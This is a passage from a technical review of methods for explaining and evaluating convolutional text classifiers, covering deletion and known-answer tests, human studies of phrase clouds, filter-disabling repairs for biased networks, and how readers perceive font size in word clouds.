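4. Count a hit if the word's sentence came from a text with that class label.

If the network assigns a hybrid document to the electronics group, for example, the top word should be in a sentence from an electronics post. The researchers discarded documents when none of the ten sentences had the predicted class. The convolutional network in the test has five-word filters, global max-pooling and a linear last layer. These are some of its hit rates:

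| Method | Yelp | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradient times input, from the probability | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input, from the probability | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| LIMSSE, from the probability | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| LRP | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input, from the class score | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Length of the gradient, from the class score | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 0.61 | 0.82 |
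| Random word | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The integrated gradient averages the gradients at 50 points between an all-zero text and the real one. LIMSSE is a version of LIME that classifies 3,000 pieces of the text, from one to six words long, and fits a linear model to the results. LIMSSE narrowly did best on 20 Newsgroups, and the integrated gradient did best on Yelp.

LRP and gradient times input have identical scores, as expected for this type of network. On Yelp, taking the gradient of the probability instead of the class score raised the hit rate from 0.86 to 0.95. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is proportional to the gradient of the difference between the class scores, so it ranks words by how much more they support one class than the other. This result is therefore good evidence for subtracting a phrase's contribution to the other class before ranking it.

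With twenty classes, the same change lowered the hit rate from 0.89 to 0.81. The probability of the electronics group also rises when a word lowers the score of the closest competing group, and such a word may be in a sentence about something else. The test counts that as a miss, even though the word helped the classifier choose electronics.

The answer key is also imperfect because positive reviews contain neutral and negative sentences, so Poerner and colleagues advise using the hit rates only to compare methods. The test checks just one word per document, so a method could get a perfect score even if the rest of its list were wrong.

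### When another phrase takes over

Deleting one word at a time did worse than choosing a random word on Yelp. The probable reason is that max-pooling replaces the deleted n-gram with the next-highest one, as in the invented example. The gap between the scores of classes k and m then shrinks by

Σ_j (p_j − p′_j) × (W_kj − W_mj)

where p_j is the pooled value of filter j before the deletion and p′_j is its value afterwards. Deletion measures how far a phrase was ahead of its replacement, while the contribution measures its whole effect.

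In the original example, deleting "new software" lowered Filter B's pooled value to 0.4. Suppose Filter B also gives "company unveiled" an activation of 1.9. Deleting "new software" now lowers the pooled value by only 0.1. The gap shrinks by 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15, from 3.0 to 2.85, and the probability of Science/Technology falls from 0.953 to 0.945. "New software" would look almost irrelevant in a deletion test, even though it produced the entire gap.

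The Yelp results fit this explanation. The random hit rate of 0.66 implies that about two-thirds of the words in a hybrid review come from reviews with the predicted class. If one phrase of praise is deleted, the filter can probably match another. In the newsgroup documents, only about a fifth of the words come from the predicted class, so good replacements are rarer, and deletion reached 0.82. On Yelp, deletion also worked much better for the study's four recurrent networks (0.79 to 0.87), which read a text word by word and do not use max-pooling.

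Using the score of only one class may explain part of the poor result, but LRP had the same limitation and still reached 0.86.

Other classifiers can also have redundant evidence for a decision. *Double Trouble* (2021) gives the example "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier labels it positive with a confidence of 1.0, and still does so when any single word is removed.

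A useful addition is to test what happens when only the listed words remain. Researchers now commonly report two scores, both based on the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the listed words are deleted, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when everything else is deleted, and should be low. In the modified example, the scores are:

| Phrase | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
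|---|---|---|
| new software | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| the company | 0.00 | 0.45 |

The two phrases have nearly the same comprehensiveness scores, but "new software" alone produces the same prediction as the whole text, while "the company" alone leaves the classes tied.

### Sufficient and necessary phrases

Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze test an n-gram by leaving the text unchanged and setting the pooled value of every filter that selected it to zero. Because they do this after max-pooling, no other n-gram can take its place. Doing this for "new software" reduces the gap from 3.0 to 0, a drop equal to the phrase's full contribution.

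They use this to define two kinds of phrases. An n-gram is necessary if silencing it changes the predicted class. A set of n-grams is sufficient if the class stays the same when all other n-grams that support it are silent. The n-grams that count against the class remain active, so a sufficient set has to outweigh them. The search for such a set works as follows:

1. Calculate each n-gram's contribution to the predicted class, minus its average contribution to the other classes.
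2. Keep the n-grams for which the result is positive.
3. Silence them one after another, starting with the weakest.
4. Stop before the class changes. The remaining n-grams form a sufficient set.

Silenced n-grams have to stay silenced throughout the search. The paper's pseudocode seems to restore the whole network before each step, in which case two interchangeable phrases could both drop out of the set.

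The examples come from small networks with 40 filters each for one-, two- and three-word phrases. In "soggy and not good", "not good" is both sufficient and necessary for the negative class. In "How tall is the building?", "how tall" is sufficient to predict that the answer is a number, but no phrase is necessary. This may be because the phrases overlap. If another filter selected "how tall is", that phrase stays active when "how tall" is silenced.

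The network also wrongly classifies "Not frightening in the least and very realistic" as negative, and "not" is necessary for that prediction. When Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze removed "not", the prediction changed to positive, with "very realistic" both sufficient and necessary. Silencing and deletion both show that the network relied on "not" without taking account of what it negated. They think the likely cause is the training set, which had only 2,250 sentences.

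Silencing is a good way to check what produced a particular decision, while deletion is better for predicting the effect of an edit.

Neither method handles redundancy perfectly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a credit model that penalises an applicant if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time assigns no importance to either. The same problem arises when a text contains two phrases that are each sufficient for the decision. The decision would change if both were absent, but not if only one was.

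### Texts unlike the training data

A more general objection is that deletion produces texts unlike those the network was trained on. Poerner and colleagues point out that the remaining text is often ungrammatical. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that replacing a word with zeros takes the sentence outside the training distribution and makes the results misleading. The probability may drop because the input is unusual, even if the deleted word was unimportant.

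*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) considers a hypothetical classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To test a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask token, a placeholder that was never in the training data. The network's output for the placeholder depends largely on its random starting weights. The word's measured importance therefore also depends largely on those weights, though most people would expect it to reflect what the network learned from data.

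As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose averaging the prediction over plausible replacements for the word. Hase and colleagues compared this with four other ways of removing words. They removed words at random and measured how much the accuracy of two pre-trained language models fell. Averaging regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did. But this may not mean that the resulting texts were stranger, since a plausible replacement can also be evidence for another class. Replacing words with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than replacing them with a mask token.

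The most effective remedy was to train the model on texts with missing words. For every training text, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label that kept only 5% to 50% of the words. Average accuracy over six datasets fell by 0.7 points, but the models became up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words. The explanation scores changed too. On the BoolQ dataset, the comprehensiveness of the best word sets found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points, so much of the original score may have come from the model's reaction to unfamiliar inputs. However, this remedy produces a different model, so it cannot be used to check a phrase cloud for a network that is already trained.

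The objection is weaker for the newsgroup networks. Arras and colleagues gave words that were missing from their set of word vectors a vector of zeros, so the training data included zeros, although probably not 50 of them in a post of 100 words. Deleting words at random also inserted as many zeros as deleting them by LRP score but did less damage, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the difference between the curves.

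Another reply is to work with whole sentences. Rychener et al. (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, trained a classifier to tell altered texts from originals. It did much worse when a whole sentence was missing than when five words were, and often performed close to chance. Hybrid documents should also be hard to tell from originals, since they consist of intact sentences. Global max-pooling in a convolutional network discards the order of the sentences, so the only unusual n-grams are those that cross a join between sentences. A ten-sentence document has just 36 of these for five-word filters.

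### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

Deletion is still the standard test, though mostly for classifiers that aren't convolutional. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *MASE*, masked the top 1, 5, 10 or 15 words in texts that a recurrent network or BERT had classified correctly. Masking the ten words their method ranked highest lowered a recurrent news classifier's accuracy by 73%, compared with 10% for ten random words. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency for large language models, using the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

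Recent papers focus more on what such scores can establish. Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They recommend stating what an explanation claims and then justifying the choice of test. Deleting the phrases tests whether the decision depends on them, and keeping only the phrases tests whether they are enough for the decision. If font size in a cloud is supposed to show how much a phrase affects the class score, the test should compare font sizes with measured changes in that score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a reporting checklist, also treats the common measures of faithfulness as not equivalent.

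Recent papers also pay more attention to how words are removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of changes to the input and the model saw such changes in training. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) adds softer versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which randomly set parts of a word's vector to zero instead of removing the whole word.

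Deletion tests that compare phrase lists also need to control for the number of words deleted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single words, word pairs and pairs of longer spans, and masks the same number of tokens for each. Otherwise, a list of ten trigrams would have an unfair advantage over a list of ten bigrams, because deleting its phrases can remove 30 words instead of 20.

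### Plain activation lists

There seems to be no published deletion or known-answer test of a plain activation list. The studies of convolutional classifiers above rank words or phrases by relevance, gradients, contributions or the effect of removing them. In the closest test, Jacovi and colleagues set activations below each filter's threshold to zero, and accuracy held up. This shows that many low activations are dispensable, but not that the classifier's decisions depend on the phrases with the highest activations.

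LRP's good results don't carry over to activation lists. These lists ignore the output weights, so, like gradient sensitivity, they mix phrases that support a class with phrases that count against it. They also depend on the arbitrary scale of each filter. Scaling up a filter's weights and scaling down its output weights to match leaves every deletion result unchanged, but can move that filter's phrases to the top of the list. An activation list could therefore pass the test for one network and fail it for another that makes identical predictions.

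In practice, the list may do better than this suggests. Many researchers, including Arras and colleagues, train with a penalty on large weights. Rescaling a filter in this way changes the penalty, which is lowest when the squares of the filter's own weights and of its output weights have equal sums. The penalty therefore discourages filters with huge activations and tiny output weights. It also shrinks output weights that are the same for every class, because they don't affect the predictions. A filter like Filter A in the invented example would therefore tend to disappear during training. But with more than two classes, a filter that only helps rule out some classes could survive, and its phrases could rank high without helping to separate the others.

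Testing this would take little work. A researcher could rank the phrases in each text by activation, by difference in contribution and at random, remove the same number of words each time, and report both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. As a second check, the researcher could use hybrid documents to measure how often the phrase with the highest activation comes from a sentence with the predicted class. For a cloud that covers a whole class, the researcher should also count how many texts contain any of its phrases.

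## Experiments with human readers of phrase clouds

Deletion tests check a list of phrases against the network without involving human readers. To find out what readers learn, some researchers have shown people explanations of a text classifier and asked them to judge the classifier or guess its output. Others have studied how people read word clouds in general, for example whether they can tell which of two words is larger.

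### Three tasks for readers

*Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compares nine ways of explaining single predictions. The networks have 50 filters each for two-, three- and four-word phrases, followed by global max-pooling and a hidden layer of 150 ReLU units. Some of the networks classify Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, and 367 crowd workers judged the explanations of their predictions. Others sort abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. Judging these explanations took more background knowledge, so the researchers recruited 121 graduates and postgraduate students.

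Because of the hidden layer, no filter belongs to a fixed class, so the comparison could not include the thresholded phrase lists of Jacovi and colleagues. The closest method is Grad-CAM-Text, which multiplies each pooled value by the gradient of the class score, ignores negative gradients, and shows the phrases with the highest totals. The other methods are LIME, LRP, the related DeepLIFT, a method based on decision trees, and random highlighting. LRP, DeepLIFT and random highlighting each have a word version and an n-gram version.

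The readers had three tasks:

1. **Choose the better network.** Readers see a text with up to three highlighted fragments for each of two networks, one of which is much less accurate. Both networks predict the same class, and readers choose the one that seems more reasonable.
2. **Guess the prediction.** Readers see up to three fragments without the text and guess its class. An answer is correct if it matches the network's prediction, even when the network is wrong.
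3. **Check an uncertain prediction.** Readers see fragments for and against a class that the network predicted with a probability below 0.7. They also see the probabilities, and guess the true class.

A correct answer scores 1 if the reader is confident and 0.5 if not, and a wrong answer scores −1 or −0.5. The averages below cover 100 texts for each task and dataset, half of them misclassified.

| Method | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Guess: reviews | Guess: abstracts | Uncertain: reviews | Uncertain: abstracts |
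|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

For the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlighting at showing which network was worse. The worse network had trained for one pass through the data instead of eight, and its F1 score was 0.81, against 0.90 for the better one. The three workers who answered each question agreed with one another barely more often than chance. For the abstracts, the worse network had been trained on only one subfield of each subject, such as quantum physics for physics. Here LRP with n-grams helped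 somewhat when both networks were right (0.24, against −0.16 for random n-grams), but no method was clearly better than the others when both were wrong.

Some of the readers' preferences had little to do with the networks. When two explanations made about equal sense, people preferred the one with more highlighted text. This hurt the decision-tree method, which tends to highlight less for the better network. Some participants also said they marked down fragments that ran across the end of a sentence, such as one that joined "algorithm" to the start of "In this paper". N-gram filters often select phrases like this, so tidying up a phrase list before publishing it may make the network look more sensible than it is.

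A phrase cloud for a whole class shows many more phrases than these explanations did, so its readers might be better at spotting a poor network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni didn't test this.

### Convincing readers and describing the network

Readers were much better at guessing the prediction. LIME scored 0.69 on the reviews, and random n-grams scored 0.12. If every reader had answered confidently, these scores would mean that about 85% and 56% of the guesses were correct. Random n-grams did better on the abstracts, probably because almost any three phrases from a mathematics paper reveal its subject.

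But a method can do well on this task without describing the network at all. If a program looked up only the predicted class and highlighted the words in the text that are most typical of that class, readers would guess the prediction almost every time. Suppose a network assigns a post to an atheism discussion group because the post contains the name "Keith". Highlighting "Keith" would be faithful, but it wouldn't help most readers guess the class. They would do better with an unfaithful explanation that highlighted "atheists". The task measures plausibility, meaning how well an explanation fits what readers already associate with the class.

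One review in the study complains about kitchen tongs, and the network gives it a 51% probability of being positive. LIME lists "comfortably" as the strongest evidence for the positive class, but the review says that the handles "didn't fit comfortably". A reader who sees only the word will take it for praise. The word may well have pushed the network towards the positive class. If so, the explanation is faithful and the network handled the sentence wrongly, but the reader can't notice this without the context.

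LRP's low score is surprising, since it did well in deletion and known-answer tests on other convolutional networks. The gap between LRP and LIME is largest for misclassified reviews, where LIME scored 0.64 and LRP with n-grams scored 0.08. One reason may be that LRP started from the score of one class, while LIME predicts changes in probability, which depend on both class scores. Starting from the probability also helped a gradient method in the hybrid-document test on Yelp. The n-gram version of LRP beat the word version on both datasets, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing LRP's words in context.

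For uncertain predictions, readers mostly agreed with the network. On the reviews, every method scored between 0.47 and 0.60 when the network was right and between −0.40 and −0.55 when it was wrong. Random words scored about as well as any other method, so the displayed probabilities may have influenced readers more than the fragments did.

An implausible explanation was sometimes more useful here. In one case, the network gave an abstract a probability of 0.48 for physics and only 0.07 for computer science, the correct class. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", both from machine learning. The reader saw that these phrases had nothing to do with physics and confidently chose computer science. A method that picked phrases resembling physics would have hidden the error.

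### A decision tree with 5,500 nodes

The decision-tree method copies the layers after the pooling. Each tree receives the 150 pooled values and applies a series of tests, such as whether the value of one filter exceeds 0.25. Each result determines the next test, until the tree reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The explanation consists of the phrases behind the tests it applied.

For the well-trained review network, the tree for the positive class has 5,537 nodes, including 2,769 leaves, and is up to 45 tests deep. Its predictions still differed from the network's on about 15% of the test reviews. The trees for the abstracts had only 325 to 565 nodes for each class and matched the network's predictions about 90% of the time.

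A flat list of phrases can't show that a phrase matters only when another is present or absent. If the network depends on thousands of such combinations, even a long list will leave out much of how it classifies text.

But the size of the tree is weak evidence that the network uses many combinations, because a tree also needs many nodes to copy a simple sum. Suppose a classifier has 13 filters, each detecting one phrase, and labels a review positive if at least seven of the phrases are present. A flat list of 13 equally weighted phrases describes this classifier completely. A tree that copies it exactly has to keep testing until it has found seven phrases present or seven absent, which takes 3,432 leaves. The review network has 150 filters, so a rule close to a weighted sum could easily have produced a tree of 5,500 nodes.

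Fitting a linear model to the same pooled values would distinguish between these explanations. If its predictions matched the network's on 97% of reviews, a list of phrases with one weight per filter would leave out little, but if they matched on only 85%, combinations would matter a lot.

### Switching off filters by vote

In the FIND experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues showed crowd workers one phrase cloud for each of a network's 30 filters and asked which class the phrases were relevant to. If the answer didn't match the class supported by the filter's output weights, the researchers switched the filter off. Ten workers judged each cloud.

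To switch off filters, they multiply the output weights W by a table Q of the same shape:

o = softmax((W ⊙ Q)p + b)

Here p contains the pooled values and b the constants for the classes, and ⊙ means multiplying each entry of W by the entry of Q in the same place. Q starts out full of ones, which changes nothing. Setting a filter's column to zero removes its contribution to every class. With two classes and two filters, switching off the first filter gives

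W = [0.1, −0.5; 0.1, 1.0]  Q = [0, 1; 0, 1]  W ⊙ Q = [0, −0.5; 0, 1.0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The researchers then retrain the last layer on the original data while leaving the filters unchanged, so the remaining weights can adapt to the loss.

A feasibility study tested whether workers can recognise useful filters. For restaurant reviews, they rated each cloud on a five-point scale from mostly positive to mostly negative. A filter got 2 points if a worker's answer strongly matched its output weights and −2 if it strongly contradicted them. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues sorted the filters by average rating into three groups of ten and switched off one or two groups at a time. These are the F1 scores, averaged over three networks for each task:

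| Filters switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Highest-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Lowest-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Highest and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Highest and lowest | 0.678 | 0.669 |

On both tasks, removing the highest-rated filters hurt performance more than removing any other single group. Removing the ten lowest-rated filters slightly improved performance on restaurant reviews, but the improvement is much smaller than the variation between the three networks, so it may be due to chance.

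The damage also depended on which filters were left. On the product task, removing the ten lowest-rated filters from the full network lowered performance by 0.008, but removing them when the ten highest-rated were already gone lowered it by 0.075. The lowest-rated filters seem to have contained information that the highest-rated ones also supplied, an overlap that a person judging one cloud at a time can't see.

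The ratings depended on the output weights as well as on the workers. For product categories, a filter's rating was its rescaled output weight for the class the worker chose. Ranking the filters by output weight alone would have shown how much the workers' judgements added.

Repeating the experiment with recurrent networks suggests that the result depends on what the clouds show. For convolutional networks, the clouds contain exactly the phrases that max-pooling selected. For recurrent networks, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had to approximate by drawing one cloud from the three words with the highest relevance in each text and another from the three with the lowest. On restaurant reviews, switching off the features that workers rated highest lowered F1 only from 0.799 to 0.798, while switching off the middle group lowered it to 0.785. Workers could read these clouds too, but their ratings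 didn't predict how much F1 would fall. The researchers suspect that the clouds described the network inaccurately. The recurrent networks also contained a lot of redundant information, so removing any one group would have had little effect anyway.

### Repairs to biased and overfitted networks

In the main experiments, workers chose the relevant class for each phrase cloud or answered that it could be either class. The majority answer determined whether a filter stayed enabled.

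| Training data | Filters switched off | Test data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.3 | Biographies | FPED | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| | | | FNED | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Newsgroup posts | 14.3 | Newsgroup posts | F1 | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| | | Web pages | F1 | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | 6 | Clothing reviews | F1 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| | | Music reviews | F1 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
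| Abusive language | 12 | Abusive language | FPED | 0.232 | 0.303 |
| | | | FNED | 0.212 | 0.220 |

The biography networks decide whether a text describes a surgeon or a nurse. They often misclassify female surgeons and male nurses because the training data contain few of either. FPED, the false positive equality difference, measures how unequally such errors fall:

FPED = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

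FPR is the share of surgeons that the network classifies as nurses. FPED is the sum of two absolute differences, one between the overall FPR and the FPR for texts with male words, and the other between the overall FPR and the FPR for texts with female words. If the network misclassifies 5% of all surgeons, 1% of those described with male words and 20% of those described with female words, the FPED is 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19. FNED is the same calculation for nurses whom the network classifies as surgeons. Both measures fell after the workers' choices, while F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.934.

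The workers had kept some filters for phrases such as "his surgical expertise", which mention both a gender and an occupation. One annotator then switched off every filter with gender words among its prominent phrases, whatever else they contained. This removed 12 filters on average and lowered FPED to 0.118 and FNED to 0.085, with almost no further loss in F1.

The newsgroup networks separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in 20 Newsgroups. Their clouds for atheism contained many artefacts, mostly names of people who posted there, such as Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These names help classify other posts from the same group but are useless on web pages about religion. After the repair, the networks did slightly worse on newsgroup posts and clearly better on web pages, where F1 for atheism rose by about 15 points. This is good evidence that the filters had relied on artefacts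 and that readers could recognise them. The evidence would have been stronger with a comparison in which the same number of filters were switched off at random, to show how much of the gain came from the workers' choices.

The artefacts in the clothing reviews were less obvious. One filter that workers rejected responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews because parents write about clothes that their children love. The pattern is real but of little use for classifying music reviews. Removing such filters raised the scores on other kinds of reviews only slightly, probably because most of the filters were already relevant.

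### Why the abusive-language repair failed

On the abusive-language data, the same procedure made the networks more biased. The networks tended to classify harmless texts about women as abusive, and FPED rose by almost a third after the workers' choices. FNED also rose slightly, but within the variation between runs. Overall F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.770. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had not expected bias to increase, and found that it also increased on a second test set of comments by Wikipedia editors.

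They noticed that many of the remaining filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers judged these phrases relevant to abuse, which they are. But the phrase doesn't reveal how much of the activation comes from "girls" and how much from "terrible". Here are invented word scores for two filters that give it the same activation:

| Phrase | Filter C | Filter D |
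|---|---|---|
| these girls are terrible | 0.3 + 2.0 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 5.0 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 4.4 = 5.0 |
| these girls are talented | 0.3 + 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.3 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 |
| these boys are talented | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 |

Filter C counts a compliment to girls as evidence of abuse, while Filter D treats both compliments alike. Yet the phrase at the top of the table would be equally large in both clouds. If the data contained many insults about boys, those insults would appear in Filter D's cloud and reveal the difference between the filters. But the training set labels sexist messages as abusive, so insults and words for women often occur together.

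A reader naturally credits the activation to the word that would matter to a person. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) describes a similar problem with highlighted words. It hypothesises that readers' own opinion of a word's importance affects how important they think it is to the model, and treats this as a form of belief bias. The instructions in the FIND experiment may have added to the problem. To keep workers' own prejudices out of the answers, they told workers not to treat gender words as a sign of either class. A worker who follows this rule will ignore "girls", see "terrible", and leave the filter on.

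This explains why biased filters stayed on, but not why the bias increased. A likely reason is that the workers removed 12 other filters and the researchers then retrained the last layer, so the networks relied more on the remaining filters. Some of the removed filters may also have responded to harmless phrases and offset the effect of the gender words. Comparing the output weights before and after retraining would help test both explanations.

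Readers caught the newsgroup artefacts more easily because a surname looks irrelevant on its own. In the abusive-language clouds, the artefact was part of a phrase that also contained a good reason for the decision. Inspection works well for artefacts that look out of place, but a filter that combines a relevant word with an unwanted one can still produce a convincing cloud.

The stricter rule, which switched off every filter with gender words, removed 18 of the 30 filters. It lowered FPED to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184, but F1 fell by 4 points. The reduction in bias was modest, and the rule requires little human judgement, since a program with a list of gender words could apply it if someone already suspected gender bias. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that their method can also address biases its users don't know about. The newsgroup result supports this for visible artefacts, but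 the abusive-language result gives reason to doubt it when the bias is within relevant phrases.

Showing each word's score would help, as would showing pairs of phrases that differ only in the gender word. A worker who sees 2.3 next to "these girls are talented" and 0.4 next to "these boys are talented" doesn't have to guess what the filter has learned.

### Judging font size

Even an accurate cloud is useful only if people can read it correctly. *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) cites a 2009 study of Wordle, a popular program for making word clouds, in which 35% of men and 49% of women under 20 did not know that font size showed frequency. Sizing phrases by activation probably causes more confusion, since people who know the usual convention will assume that large phrases are frequent.

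Readers who understand the convention still have to compare words of different shapes. Alexander, Chang and colleagues, in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, ran a series of experiments with 301 participants. In most of them, participants saw a cloud with two highlighted words and clicked on the one in the larger font. The researchers varied whether the word in the larger font was also the longer or taller one. These are the shares of correct answers when the font sizes differed by only about 5%:

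| Experiment | Shape agrees with font size | Same shape | Shape contradicts font size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, English words | 99% | 94% | 87% |
| Letter height, random letters | 97% | 91% | 68% |
| Find the largest word, random letters | 89% | 83% | 66% |

In the first row, for example, participants chose between a five-letter word in the larger font and an eight-letter word in the smaller one. Letter height refers to letters that rise above or drop below the line, such as "h" and "g". When both words had the same font size, participants chose the longer one 59% of the time and the taller one 67%. Further tests showed that a word's width matters more than its number of letters.

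Participants judged the font sizes of English words of different lengths almost perfectly once the sizes differed by 15%. Alexander and colleagues conclude that the biases are consistent but surprisingly small. They also removed the effect of word width by drawing a coloured box around each word, whose size depended only on the font size.

The biases may be larger in phrase clouds, because phrases vary more in length than the words in these experiments. "Canadian Press" has twice as many characters as "in Iraq", and "UNITED NATIONS" consists entirely of tall letters. Activations can also be nearly equal, as with "was super intriguing" (10.01) and "go wrong bringing" (9.90) in the Yelp filter that Jacovi and colleagues examined. If the first is 20 pixels high, the second is 19.8, and no reader will see the difference. This does little harm here, because such a small difference in activation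 hardly affects the network's output. Readers are more likely to be misled when a long phrase in a slightly smaller font looks like the filter's main pattern.

### Alternatives to the standard cloud

Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017), in *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, tested other ways of showing the same numbers. They arranged words in rows, in columns or without any order, and showed each word's value by font size, colour intensity, a bar or a circle. They ran four studies with different participants:

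| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much larger one value is than another | 60 | Bars and circles were more accurate than font size and colour. Columns with bars did best. |
| Find a given word among 50 | 60 | Font size and colour were about 1.2 seconds faster than bars and circles. |
| Match 24 words to one of four medical specialities in 10 seconds | 150 | There was no clear difference. |
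| Name the problems behind 24 words from hospital reviews | 150 | There was no clear difference, even from a plain list without values. |

Font size therefore makes words easy to find but their values hard to read. It also directs attention. In the hospital study, participants looked at the words for 30 seconds and then wrote down the problems they remembered. They mentioned a problem more often when its words were large. Felix and colleagues had not planned this analysis, but its result fits their finding that people located large words faster.

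If font size shows how often filters select a phrase, readers will remember frequent phrases such as "the company", even if those phrases don't affect which class the classifier chooses. Columns with bars seem better than a cloud for listing phrases. Each bar could show the difference between a phrase's contributions to two classes, extending left for one class and right for the other. A standard cloud would need colour or some other mark to show negative values.

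Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues found in *An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs* that people also understood the underlying topics much better when white space or colour separated words into groups by meaning. But grouping a filter's phrases this way could misrepresent the filter. "Go wrong bringing" would appear among the complaints, although the Yelp filter counts it as praise. Grouping phrases by their word scores, as Jacovi and colleagues do, is more faithful to the filter but harder to follow.

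Better layouts help people read the numbers correctly, but they can't make up for a bad choice of numbers. A bar chart of activations leaves out the output weights, and it may mislead more people than a cloud because they can read it more precisely. The longer filter summaries of Jacovi and colleagues present better-chosen information but are harder to read.

Researchers could test both qualities together by asking readers to predict how the network will score new phrases. After studying a filter's cloud, a reader would see pairs such as "these girls are talented" and "these boys are talented" and say which one the filter scores higher, or whether the scores are about the same. The network's actual scores are the correct answers, so a convincing but inaccurate explanation would lead to wrong predictions. Other groups of readers could do the same task with word scores or a plain list of frequent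 phrases. If the cloud's readers did no better than those with the plain list, they would have learned little about the filter from the cloud beyond which phrases are common in the data.

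## Repeating the reading on other data and on untrained networks

A description of a filter may fit only the texts used to make its list of phrases. To test this, a researcher can make a new list from another collection of texts and check whether the description still fits. Readers may also find a pattern in a list that random weights could have produced just as well. To test this, the researcher can make the same kind of list using random weights or an untrained network and check whether readers find patterns there too.

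In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the second problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because they tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Making a phrase list involves a similar search. A program picks ten n-grams out of perhaps a hundred thousand, and the reader looks for anything they have in common.

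The best evidence on both controls comes from studies of language models. Researchers often explain a neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, by listing the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts have in common.

### One neuron on three corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT without training it further. The corpora were questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a general sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. BERT's last layer gives each sentence a vector of 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

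In each of three datasets, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings had nothing obvious in common. The top Quora questions included several about the meaning of a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. The top sentences from the novels described characters taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

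To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues made three kinds of ten-sentence lists: the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, and sentences drawn at random. A random direction scores a sentence by the dot product of its vector with 768 random weights, much as a filter scores an n-gram. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

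| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

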